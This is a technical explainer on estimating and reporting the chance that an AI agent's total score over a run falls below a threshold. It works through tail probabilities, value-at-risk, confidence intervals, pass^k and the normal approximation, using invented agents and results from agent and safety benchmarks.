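# Estimating and Reporting the Chance That an AI Agent's Total Score Falls Below a Threshold

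## The chance that a total score falls below a threshold

An AI agent is a system, typically built around a large language model, that takes a series of actions to carry out a task, such as answering a customer, repairing software or managing the stock of a simulated shop. Evaluators set the agent many tasks, score each result and usually report the average. An operator who plans to leave the agent working for months also needs to know how often a long stretch of work will end badly. The average is a poor guide to this when most results are small gains and a few are large losses. A better measure is the probability that the agent's total score falls below a level that matters.

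An *episode* is one complete attempt by the agent, and it ends in a numerical score. A *run* is a fixed number of consecutive episodes whose scores the evaluator adds up. If a run has n episodes with scores X_1, X_2, …, X_n, its *total score* is

S_n = X_1 + X_2 + … + X_n.

The *threshold* c is the total below which a run counts as bad, and the evaluator fixes it before testing. The *tail probability* is the probability that the total score of a run falls below the threshold:

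P(S_n < c).

A distribution gives every possible total and its probability, and its "tail" is the outlying end. *Minimizing the Outage Probability in a Markov Decision Process* (Corlay and Sibel, 2023) studies the chance that the total reward an agent collects over time falls below a threshold. The paper calls this chance the outage probability, a term also used by engineers who work on communication channels.

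A probability is appropriate here because an agent's total score varies when it repeats the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports results for six agent configurations, each run ten times on a set of software-repair tasks. The results varied even at temperature 0, the setting that should remove random choice from a language model's output, because the software that serves the model and the environment around it add randomness. The total from one run is therefore a single draw from the distribution of possible totals.

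A tail probability is also an average. If each run is marked 1 when its total falls below the threshold and 0 otherwise, the tail probability is the average mark over very many runs. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) uses the same method. It assigns 1 to a path through a control problem that leads to an error state and 0 to any other path, so the expected value of this number equals the risk.

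### An agent with rare large losses

An invented agent scores +1 in 98% of episodes and −20 in the 2% where it fails, and each run has 100 episodes. All the figures for it below come from direct calculation. Each failure lowers the total by 21 points compared with a success (the point not gained plus the 20 lost), so a run with K failures has a total of 100 − 21K. The average score is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−20) = 0.58 per episode, or 58 per run.

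| Failures in 100 episodes | Total score | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3% |
| 1 | 79 | 27.1% |
| 2 | 58 | 27.3% |
| 3 | 37 | 18.2% |
| 4 | 16 | 9.0% |
| 5 or more | −5 or lower | 5.1% |

With the threshold at 0, the tail probability is the bottom row, 5.1%, or about one run in twenty.

A steadier agent scores +1 in 79% of episodes and −1 in 21%. Its average per episode is also 0.58 and its average total over 100 episodes is also 58, so a leaderboard of average scores would show the two agents as equal. The steadier agent's total falls below 0 only if it fails at least 51 of the 100 episodes, which happens in fewer than one run in ten billion.

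In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), two models had nearly equal averages but different numbers of bankruptcies. The benchmark had language models run online stores for a simulated year from a starting stake of ¥100,000, with five such years per model. (The paper calls each year an episode, which is a run in the terms above.) Claude Opus 4.7 finished with ¥259,000 on average and never went bankrupt. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with ¥258,000 on average and went bankrupt in two of its five runs. GPT-5.5 had a much higher average, ¥702,000, and also went bankrupt twice. If two bankruptcies landed at random among the ten Opus runs, both would fall to the same model 44% of the time, so these results don't establish that one Opus model is safer than the other.

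In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) combine several measures of an agent into one reliability score. They leave safety out because, they argue, averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

### Spread, asymmetry and independence

The two invented agents differ in the shape of their distributions, which a few standard terms describe. The *variance* of a score is the average squared distance from its mean, and the *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the score. For the agent with rare losses, the variance of one episode's score is 21² × 0.02 × 0.98 = 8.64.

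Extending the calculation from one episode to a whole run requires assuming that episodes are *independent*, meaning that their results carry no information about one another. Variances of independent scores add up, so a run of 100 episodes has a variance of 864 and a standard deviation of 29.4, compared with 8.1 for the steadier agent. The mean total grows in proportion to the number of episodes, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to its square root, so long runs of an agent with a positive mean score tend to be safer than short ones. This reasoning fails if episode failures cluster, or if the agent is not *ergodic*, meaning that its average along one long run differs from its average over many separate runs.

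Standard deviation treats both sides of the mean alike. *Skewness* measures the asymmetry between them. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is negative when rare large losses stretch the lower side of the distribution. Total scores over 100 episodes have a skewness of −0.69 for the agent with rare losses and −0.14 for the steadier one. Any method that uses only the mean and the variance misses this difference.

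An evaluator has to estimate these quantities from a limited number of runs. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the data by a procedure that would capture the true value 95% of the time if the whole experiment were repeated many times. Intervals based on counts of bad runs are often uncomfortably wide.

### Choices that fix the quantity

An evaluator can't say how often an agent fails badly until they have chosen the length of the run, the threshold, and when the threshold applies.

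The chance that a total falls below a threshold can depend strongly on the number of episodes in the run. For the agent with rare losses and a threshold of 0, the chance is 2% after one episode. It rises to 33% after 20 episodes, because even 19 successes cannot offset a single failure, then falls to 5.1% after 100 and 0.7% after 200. Tests with runs of 20 and 200 episodes would therefore give very different results for the same agent, and both would be correct. The sensible run length is the period over which it is fair to let gains make up for losses, such as an accounting year or the life of a contract.

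The expected number of bad runs also depends on how many runs the agent will perform in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that a system tested on thousands or millions of inputs may meet billions after release. Ten thousand runs of the invented agent would include about 500 bad ones. The worst result in a test is a poor substitute for a tail probability because it tends to fall as the number of runs grows. *Vending-Bench* (2025), a test in which models operate a simulated vending machine, lists each model's lowest final net worth over five runs beside the average. With no change to the invented agent, at least one total falls below 0 in 23% of tests with five runs and in 93% of tests with fifty.

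The threshold should come from a specific consequence outside the test. In the vending business that Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) built for *AhaBench*, the consequence is bankruptcy at a net loss of $500. The rule in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines two separate decisions, a minimum acceptable return and a limit on the probability of a return below it. Established industries have also had to choose such a limit. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and the industrial safety grade SIL 4, which requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000.

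When many runs end on the same total, a small change in the threshold can greatly change the chance of falling below it. The invented agent ends below 0 in 5.1% of runs but below −5 in only 1.5%, because its most common total below 0 is exactly −5. Whether the threshold itself is included also matters, since 5.1% of runs end below 16 and 14.1% end at or below 16. The main reason to fix the threshold before seeing the scores is that an evaluator could otherwise choose whichever figure looked better.

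In an example from Corlay and Sibel, the better of two policies depends on the threshold. A robot collects cans on a battery that is either high or low. Searching gives a reward of 0.9 per step but may drain a low battery, which brings a penalty of 1 for the rescue. Waiting gives 0.4 per step with no risk. The total discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step. Starting from a low battery, a robot that always searches totals 3.18 on average, and one that always waits totals exactly 2. Waiting is better if the aim is a total above 1.8, because it always succeeds, but searching is better if the aim is 2.2, which waiting never reaches.

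An easy precaution is to recompute the results at nearby thresholds. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, includes such a check, though its threshold applies to the score on a single task. It ranked agents by the share of tasks they passed on all three attempts, using a pass mark of 0.75. The ranking changed little for pass marks between 0.70 and 0.80, where its rank correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order). At a pass mark of 0.90, the correlation fell to 0.74.

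The remaining choice is whether the total must be below the threshold at the end of the run or at any point during it. Suppose the invented agent fails in its first episode and succeeds in the other 99. Its total is −20 after the first episode, stays below 0 until the twenty-first, and ends at 79. This run is bad by the any-time rule but good by the end-of-run rule. Over all runs, 5.1% end below 0 and 40% are below 0 at some point.

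Part of that 40% arises because a run that starts at 0 has no reserve. Even the steadier agent dips below 0 at some point in 27% of its runs, usually by a point or two in the first few episodes. With an any-time threshold of −10, its chance of falling below the threshold is less than one in a million. The agent with rare losses still falls below −10 in at least 18% of runs, because a failure in any of the first ten episodes is enough.

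Finance researchers have also studied this distinction. Mathys, Farkas and Vasiljević (2020), in *Intra-Horizon Expected Shortfall and Risk Structure in Models with Jumps*, argue that measuring market risk only at the end of a trading period is generally inadequate by itself, and they add measures based on the lowest value the position reaches during the period. Because the lowest value can never be higher than the final one, the any-time probability is always at least as large as the end-of-run probability. Calculating the any-time probability means finding the chance that a process reaches a given level before a given date, which insurance mathematicians study in ruin theory.

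Which rule fits depends on whether a breach can be undone. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), a simulation in which an agent runs a company, Claude Fable 5's best run started with $1 million, spent much of it early on growth, and finished with $12.6 million. An any-time threshold close to the starting balance would count this run as a failure, which seems wrong if the company could always pay its bills. But if the same dip had led a bank to close the company, it would never have earned the later millions. Fan and colleagues include this kind of closure in their simulation by ending a year on the tenth consecutive day with a negative bank balance. Two of GPT-5.5's years ended this way on day 17, before any revenue had arrived.

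The two versions are also equal if a run stops at the moment of breach, because its total can no longer recover. Partly for this reason, Cheng and colleagues freeze a bankrupt run's profit at its last value. They then average profit over the days of the year to capture what the final balance leaves out. In their setting without staged incidents, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished with an average profit of $495 over five runs, but its profit averaged over all days was −$10. Three of the runs recovered late and two went bankrupt. From here on, "tail probability" means the end-of-run version.

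### The inverse question: value-at-risk

A tail probability is calculated for a given total. We can also fix the probability and find the total, such as the level that the worst 5% of runs fall to or below. That level is a *quantile* of the distribution, known in finance as *value-at-risk*. Ma and Yu (2016) pose both problems in *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*.

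Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, define the value-at-risk at level α as the smallest number λ for which

P(S_n ≤ λ) ≥ α.

For the agent with rare losses, 1.5% of runs total −26 or lower. Adding the runs that end at −5 brings the share to 5.1%, so the value-at-risk at α = 5% is −5. For the steadier agent, it is 44 at the same α. At α = 1%, the agent with rare losses has a value-at-risk of −26. Mathys and colleagues follow the custom of reversing the sign, so that a loss of 5 appears as +5, and it helps to check which convention a source uses.

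Let λ be one agent's value-at-risk at level α. Xia and Pan prove that another agent has a higher value-at-risk at that level if and only if its probability of ending with a total score of λ or lower is less than α. For example, an agent beats a 5% value-at-risk of −5 if it ends at −5 or lower in fewer than 5% of runs.

They use this to search for the best policy, meaning the best rule for picking an action in each situation. The search starts with any policy and calculates its value-at-risk, then finds the policy with the smallest probability of ending at or below that value. If that probability is less than α, the new policy has a higher value-at-risk, which becomes the next target. If no policy gets below α, the current one is optimal. For total scores over a fixed number of steps, the best action also depends on how far the agent still is from its target, so Xia and Pan add the remaining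 distance to the description of the situation. The policy can then choose safer actions when the agent is well ahead, and may have to choose riskier ones when the agent is behind near the end.

The tail probability is the more natural figure when the threshold has a meaning of its own, as bankruptcy does. Value-at-risk suits cases where nobody can name a critical total but people agree on how rare a bad run should be. The mean bad total, which is the average total among runs below the threshold, measures how deep the losses go beyond the cut-off, which the other two figures do not.

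Both also need the actual scores rather than their averages. Ma and Yu show this with a shop that manages its stock over two periods. They replaced each reward, which depended on how many items customers bought, with its expected value. The best achievable average total stayed at 6.5625, but the smallest achievable probability of ending at or below 7.5 rose from 31% to 75%. An evaluation log that stores only the average score for each task loses the same kind of information, and no later calculation can recover it.

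## Estimating the chance by counting repeated runs

The most direct way to estimate a tail probability is to perform many runs and count the bad ones. If b of M runs end below the threshold, the estimate is b/M. Counting needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution of totals, so it suits the agent with rare large losses as well as the steadier one. It does need the runs to be independent, and the agent and its tasks to stay the same throughout, so that every run has the same probability q of being bad. The number of bad runs B then follows a *binomial distribution*:

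P(B = b) = C(M, b) · q^b · (1 − q)^(M − b),

where C(M, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs out of M.

Five bad runs in 100 give an estimate of 5%, but an agent with a true tail probability of 3% or 8% could easily produce the same count. The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, which two statisticians published in 1934, is the range of values of q that fit the count reasonably well. *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) gives the equations for a 95% interval. The lower end q_L and the upper end q_U solve

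P(B ≥ b) = 0.025 when q = q_L, and P(B ≤ b) = 0.025 when q = q_U.

A count of b or more would be unlikely if the true value were below q_L, and a count of b or fewer would be unlikely if it were above q_U. *Towards Automated Recommendation of Steady-State Detection Algorithms for Software Performance Benchmarks* (2026) gives these two ends as quantiles of the beta distribution, which most spreadsheets can calculate. The lower end, q_L, is the 2.5% quantile with parameters b and M − b + 1, and the upper end, q_U, is the 97.5% quantile with parameters b + 1 and M − b. For 5 bad runs in 100, the interval is 1.6% to 11.3%.

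A more familiar interval is b/M plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly for rare events. When b is 0, its width is zero, even after only a few runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control policies, uses Clopper-Pearson because intervals based on the normal distribution contain the true value much less often than they should when it is close to 0 or 1. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that the Clopper-Pearson lower limit has at least the stated confidence for any number of trials. This guarantee makes the interval somewhat wider, because counts are whole numbers.

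### When no run is bad

Suppose all five runs in a test end above the threshold. The estimate is 0%, which nobody should believe, and the useful figure is the highest tail probability that the result leaves open. M independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − q)^M. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/M).

With M = 5, clean runs rule out only tail probabilities above 45% at 95% confidence, because an agent that ended badly in 45% of its runs would still have five clean runs about one time in twenty. *Vending-Bench* has five runs per model, and so does the online-store benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.7 never went bankrupt.

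This limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is at the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end, and its upper limit after five clean runs is 52%. A report can give either limit if the kind is stated. The lower end is always 0 after a clean test, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and raising it takes a very large sample when failures are rare.

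The rule of three approximates the upper limit as 3/M. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate networks, uses this rule to plan its sample, and its design calls for a few hundred runs in each condition to claim that the probability of damage is below 1%. The approximation is poor for very small tests (it gives 60% for five runs) and good from about thirty runs.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows how to word such a result. Its evaluator produced no false positives on 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate. The test passed because this limit was below the 20% tolerance the protocol had set in advance, and the paper adds that the result does not mean the false-positive rate is zero.

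### How many runs are enough

Showing that a tail probability is low takes far fewer runs than measuring it. The standard error of b/M is √(q(1 − q)/M), so reducing it to a tenth of q takes M = 100(1 − q)/q runs.

| Tail probability | Clean runs needed to show it is no higher | Runs needed to estimate it to within a tenth of its value (one standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 900 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,900 |
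| 1% | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99,900 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) arrives at the same 299 for a harm rate of 1%, and notes that AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is big enough to meet it. It also calculates that 138 clean trials should double someone's odds in favour of an acceptable rate, and 458 should multiply them by ten. These numbers match a comparison of a 1% rate with a 0.5% rate. Sending one harmful request takes little compute, but a run of the invented agent is 100 episodes, so 299 runs are 29,900 episodes and 9,900 runs are nearly a million.

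Good agents also often fail a clean-run test. An agent with a true tail probability of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would complete 299 runs without a bad one only 22% of the time. An evaluator can allow one bad run, but must decide this in advance and do 473 runs instead. Extending the test only after finding a bad run in the first 299 would not give the same guarantee.

Small tests give estimates that are just as imprecise when they do contain bad runs. Claude Opus 4.6 went bankrupt in two of five simulated years in the online-store benchmark, which gives an interval of 5% to 85% for its chance of bankruptcy.

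### Reusing the episodes

Counting bad runs discards most of the information a test records. A run that ends at 16 and a run that ends at 100 both count as good, although the first contained four failures and the second none. If episodes are independent, we can make better use of their scores, because the distribution of one episode's score determines the distribution of the total.

The calculation adds one episode at a time. If the probability of every possible total after n − 1 episodes is known, then

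P(S_n = s) = Σ P(X = x) · P(S_(n−1) = s − x),

where the sum runs over the possible scores x of one episode. This operation is a *convolution*. For the invented agent, the possible totals after two episodes are 2 (probability 96.04%), −19 (3.92%) and −40 (0.04%). Ninety-eight more steps give the table of totals in the previous section. With many different scores it is quicker to use the characteristic function, a transform of the distribution that turns the sum of independent scores into a product. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use it to find the distribution of an average over repeated attempts, where n attempts simply raise the function for one attempt to the nth power.

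Resampling, or the *bootstrap*, gives nearly the same answer by simulation. The evaluator draws 100 scores at random from the recorded episodes, putting each one back before the next draw, and adds them up. The evaluator repeats this 100,000 times and uses the share of totals below the threshold as the estimate. If the log holds 500 episodes with 10 failures, the estimate will be very close to 5.1%, the exact probability for a failure rate of 2%.

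The 100,000 totals were all simulated from the same 500 episodes. A binomial interval on them would run from about 4.9% to 5.2%, but it would reflect only the noise in the simulation, not the uncertainty from having just 500 episodes.

Drawing with replacement also biases the estimate, an effect Milletarì and Kundu describe for a related quantity. A resampled run can include the same episode twice, and the repeat is not an independent result. For the invented agent, the resampled estimate from a test of 500 episodes averages about 6.7% over many such tests, against a true value of 5.1%. Drawing 100 different episodes each time removes the bias, because any 100 distinct episodes from a set of independent ones are statistically equivalent to a real run. With 10 failures in 500, that version gives 3.1%, and its difference from the true 5.1% is small compared with the uncertainty in the failure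 rate itself.

### Uncertainty about the failure rate

Ten failures in 500 episodes give an estimated failure rate of 2%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of about 0.96% to 3.65%. The tail probability always rises with the failure rate, so the two ends of this interval convert directly into a range for the tail probability:

| Failure rate per episode | Chance that a run of 100 totals below 0 |
|---|---|
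| 0.96% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 5.1% |
| 3.65% | 30% |

The tail probability is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, even though the calculation from the failure rate is exact. A relative error in the failure rate produces a relative error about three and a half times as large in the tail probability, because a bad run needs at least five failures. Refining the summation would not reduce this uncertainty. Ten times as much testing, with 100 failures in 5,000 episodes, would narrow the range only to between about 2.4% and 9.7%.

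Reusing episodes still helps because it takes fewer episodes to get a precise estimate. The same 500 episodes make only five runs, and five runs of this agent include no bad run 77% of the time, which leaves a two-sided interval from 0 to 52%. Estimating the 5.1% chance of a bad run to within a tenth of its value would take about 187,000 episodes by counting runs and about 59,000 by reusing episodes. This saving depends entirely on the episodes being independent. If failures cluster within runs, the estimate from reused episodes can be badly wrong, while the direct count of runs stays valid.

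Resampling cannot account for an event that is absent from the log. Suppose the agent also has a 0.1% chance per episode of a disaster that loses 200 points. At least one disaster would occur in 9.5% of runs, each of which would end below 0, so the true tail probability would be about 14%. But a log of 500 episodes would contain no disasters 61% of the time (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61), and the evaluator would then estimate about 5%, however many times they resampled.

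The zero-count formula gives an upper limit on the rate of such unseen events, which is 0.6% per episode after 500 episodes without a disaster. At that rate, 45% of runs would include a disaster. This matches the figure from five clean runs because 500 episodes are five runs. To say anything stronger about failures that the test has never produced, an evaluator needs more episodes, a justified assumption about the tail, or a method such as importance sampling that makes rare failures more frequent and corrects for having done so.

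### pass^k as a special case

Many agent benchmarks already report a tail probability under another name. The metric *pass^k* is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task on all of k attempts, and it first appeared in τ-bench, a test of agents that serve customers. Give each attempt a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let a run be k attempts. The total falls below k if any attempt fails, so

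pass^k = 1 − P(S_k < k).

If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability ρ, then pass^k is ρ^k. The true ρ is unknown, so evaluators estimate pass^k from n attempts with c successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k).

This is the share of all possible groups of k different attempts in which every attempt succeeded, and it is 0 when c is less than k. It uses the same idea as drawing different episodes to make a resampled run, and it is unbiased for the same reason. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that each attempt must leave the outside world as it was before, or later attempts will not be comparable with earlier ones. This condition is easy to miss in agent tests.

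An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value. *AgentWorld* (2026) takes an agent with 8 successes in 10 attempts, calculates pass^8 as C(8, 8)/C(10, 8) = 1/45, or 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or 16.8%. With ten attempts, the estimator can give only 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, depending on whether the agent succeeded at most 7 times, 8, 9 or 10. At a true success rate of 80%, these estimates average 16.8% over many tests, but their standard deviation is 30 percentage points. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 8 successes in 10 is 44% to 97%, which gives a range for pass^8 of about 0.2% to 82%, so ten attempts are too few to say much about the chance of eight successes in a row.

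The alternative is to put the observed rate straight into the formula, as (c/n)^k. Milletarì and Kundu show that this estimate is too high on average when k is above 1. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses it for its Thinkingbox benchmark of 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each, because the unbiased estimator is 0 for every task with fewer than k successes. That hides the difference between tasks an agent sometimes solves and tasks it never solves. Using (c/n)^k seems a fair choice for a chart that compares tasks, but in a claim about how often an agent will succeed on all k attempts, its upward bias would overstate the agent's reliability.

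The estimate has to be made for each task and then averaged, as figures in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* show. The coding model DeepSWE-preview, running in the R2E-Gym software, solved 34.4% of software-repair tasks per attempt. If every task had that success rate, pass^5 would be 0.5%. The measured figure was 15.5%, because the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves more generally that attempts sharing a hidden condition have a pass^k at least as high as independent attempts with the same average success rate.

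### How much repeated runs differ in practice

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* is also one of the largest direct measurements of run-to-run variation. It tested three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. Each model worked in two *scaffolds*, the programs that pass its commands to the computer, and at two temperatures. Repeating each of the 12 combinations ten times produced 60,000 attempts. A run here is one pass through the 500 tasks, and its total score is the number of tasks solved.

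The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold averaged 31.4%, with single runs from 28.8% to 32.4%. That model's attempts diverged early, with the first differing token (a word or piece of a word) at a median position of 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. Two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced identical text for 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and ended by putting its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

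The paper recommends choosing the number of runs from the size of the difference that matters. To detect a gap Δ between two agents' average scores, with a standard deviation σ between runs, each agent needs about

n = 2 · ((1.96 + 0.84) · σ / Δ)²

runs. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a gap of 2 points takes 9 runs per agent and a gap of 1 point takes 36. Tail probabilities are much more expensive. To tell a tail probability of 5% from one of 2.5% by the same standard takes about 900 runs per agent. A benchmark with ten runs per agent can therefore be quite good at ranking averages and useless for ranking the risk of a bad run.

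The spread between these runs also understates the uncertainty about new work, because all ten runs used the same 500 tasks.

### Repeating the same prompt

Two sets of tests from 2026 repeatedly sampled single responses from language models, where running thousands of trials is practical. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark made up largely of requests that a model should refuse. All four models were old by late 2026. Each model received each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8, and another language model judged the responses.

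With three responses per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma had almost equal safety scores of 0.989 and 0.978. With 100 responses per prompt, 7.8% of GPT-OSS-20B's responses and 19.5% of Gemma's were failures. These rates depend heavily on the definition of a failure, just as the chance of a low total score depends on the threshold. If only openly harmful responses count, the rates fall to 1.3% and 5.4%. The higher rates also include gibberish, which made up 6.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's responses, and responses that failed to refuse clearly but weren't openly harmful, which made up 14.1% of Gemma's.

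Broadwater makes a stronger claim in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), that testing each prompt only a few times systematically underestimates how often failures occur. This can't be right as a statement about averages, because a small sample makes the measured failure rate noisy but doesn't bias it downward. The number of responses also doesn't explain the gap between the two models' scores and their failure rates. Applying the benchmark's scoring to the label rates from 100 responses gives about 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.88 for Gemma, well below the scores from three responses. Some of the difference therefore probably comes from how the two sets of responses were sampled or judged.

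A later, much larger test settles the point fairly well. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts five times each, then separately ran them 150 times each.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
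| Prompts with at least one failure, 5 per prompt | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 150 per prompt | 1,554 | 290 |

The overall failure rate hardly changed, but the number of prompts known to cause failures doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen had no failures in five responses, 16% produced a failure in the larger sample. The zero-count formula leaves room for this, because five responses without a failure exclude only failure rates above 45% for that prompt. A prompt that fails 10% of the time passes all five trials 59% of the time. The automated judge agreed with a human rater on only 80% of a sample of 200 responses, so its errors could add false failures to the count of prompts, particularly with 150 responses per prompt.

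The best way to divide a fixed number of test attempts therefore depends on the runs the agent will face. If a run consists of many different tasks, a few attempts at each of many tasks give a good estimate of the average failure rate, which the summation uses. If the agent will do the same job a hundred times in a row, the average over other jobs is of little use. On a job with a 10% failure rate, the invented agent would fail ten times in 100 episodes on average, for an expected total of −110, but five test attempts at that job would more often than not show no failures.

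An evaluator can also run extra attempts on the tasks where failure seems most likely. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the first five responses and the wording of the prompts, then used it to rank the prompts with no observed failures. The top 10% of the ranking contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. The evaluator has to leave these extra attempts out of the count for the tail probability, because tasks picked for their risk fail more often than the tasks the agent will meet in use.

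## The normal approximation for total scores

Adding up a run episode by episode, as convolution does, takes the probability of every possible score. The normal approximation takes only two numbers, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of one episode's score. It relies on the *central limit theorem*. If the episodes are independent, all have the same distribution and σ is finite, the theorem says that the standardized total

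Z_n = (S_n − nμ) / (σ√n)

has a distribution that approaches the standard normal distribution as n grows. The standard normal distribution is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Φ(z) is the probability it gives to values below z. Since the total is below c exactly when Z_n is below (c − nμ)/(σ√n), the estimate is

P(S_n < c) ≈ Φ( (c − nμ) / (σ√n) ).

The number inside Φ, written z from here on, is how many standard deviations the threshold is above the mean total. It is negative when the threshold is below the mean.

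The theorem holds because the shape of a single score's distribution matters less as more scores are added. The skewness of the total, for example, is the skewness of a single score divided by √n. For the agent with rare large losses, the score from one episode has a skewness of −6.86, and the total over 100 episodes has a skewness of −0.69. Bringing the skewness to −0.1 would take about 4,700 episodes.

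### Exact and approximate figures

The invented agent's total over 100 episodes has a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 29.4. For a threshold of 0, z is −58/29.4 = −1.97, and the normal approximation gives a 2.4% chance that the total falls below 0. The exact probability is 5.1%, so an operator who relied on the approximation would see about twice as many totals below 0 as expected.

Part of the gap comes from the total moving in steps of 21. No run ends between −5 and 16, so the exact chance is the same for every threshold in that range, while the normal estimate rises from 1.6% to 7.7% across it. The usual remedy is a *half-step correction*, which moves the threshold to the midpoint between the two nearest possible totals. Here the midpoint is 5.5, which gives an estimate of 3.7%.

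| Agent and threshold | Exact | Normal | Normal with half-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare large losses, total below 0 | 5.1% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Rare large losses, total below −50 | 0.093% | 0.012% | 0.004% |
| Steadier agent, total below 44 | 3.6% | 4.3% | 3.3% |

For a threshold of −50, the nearest possible totals are −47 and −68, so the correction lowers the threshold to −57.5 and makes the estimate worse. The uncorrected estimate is more accurate only because two errors partly cancel.

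At −50, the absolute error is less than a tenth of a percentage point, too small to notice on a plot of the two distributions. The relative error is much larger, because the exact probability is nearly eight times the normal estimate. The normal estimate is too low because the normal curve falls faster with each extra failure. The exact probability of eight failures is 0.24 times that of seven, while the same step multiplies the height of the normal curve, which is proportional to e^(−z²/2), by 0.06. From nine failures to ten, the two factors are 0.19 and 0.02. These differences compound, so the relative error grows as the threshold moves further from the mean.

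Longer runs don't fix this when the threshold stays the same. With 200 episodes, the invented agent's total falls below 0 in 0.7% of runs, and the normal approximation gives 0.26%. With 1,000 episodes, the exact chance is about 5 in 100 million, and the approximation is too low by a factor of 240. The mean total grows faster than the standard deviation, so a threshold of 0 lies more standard deviations below the mean as runs get longer. The central limit theorem applies at a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean, where the error does shrink. With 1,000 episodes, a total of 394 is two standard deviations below the mean, and the exact chance of falling below it is 3.3%, compared with a normal estimate of 2.3%.

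The normal approximation can also be wrong for the steadier agent. It works quite well for the chance of a total below 44, but for a total below 0, more than seven standard deviations below the mean, it is too low by a factor of about 60. That error would rarely matter, since the approximate and actual chances are both far below one in a billion.

Planning with the formula can go wrong in the same way. An evaluator might ask how many episodes the invented agent must run for its tail probability at 0 to fall to 1%. The normal distribution has 1% of its probability below −2.326, so the formula gives n = (2.326σ/μ)², or 139 episodes. The exact chance of a total below 0 after 139 episodes is 2.2%.

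### Gambles repeated many times

Martinez and Zeilberger (2023), in *A Guide to the Risk-Averse Gambler and Resolving the St. Petersburg Paradox*, compared the approximation with exact probabilities for gambles that slightly favour the player. They represent a single play as a polynomial with one term per outcome, using the payoff as the exponent and the probability as the coefficient. Raising this polynomial to the nth power gives every possible total after n plays and its probability, which is convolution in algebraic form. In one of their gambles, the player loses 1 with probability 9/10 and wins 10 with probability 1/10, for an average gain of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 3.3 per play.

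| Number of plays | Exact chance of finishing ahead | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5487 | 0.6191 |
| 1,000 | 0.8418 | 0.8310 |
| 10,000 | 0.99887 | 0.99878 |

Martinez and Zeilberger call the last result "very close", which is right for the chance of finishing ahead. The chance of *not* finishing ahead is 0.113% against an estimate of 0.122%. That relative error of 8% is slightly larger than the 7% error at 1,000 plays, even though there are ten times as many plays. (The error-function formula printed in the paper doesn't reproduce these estimates, but Φ(μ√n/σ) does.)

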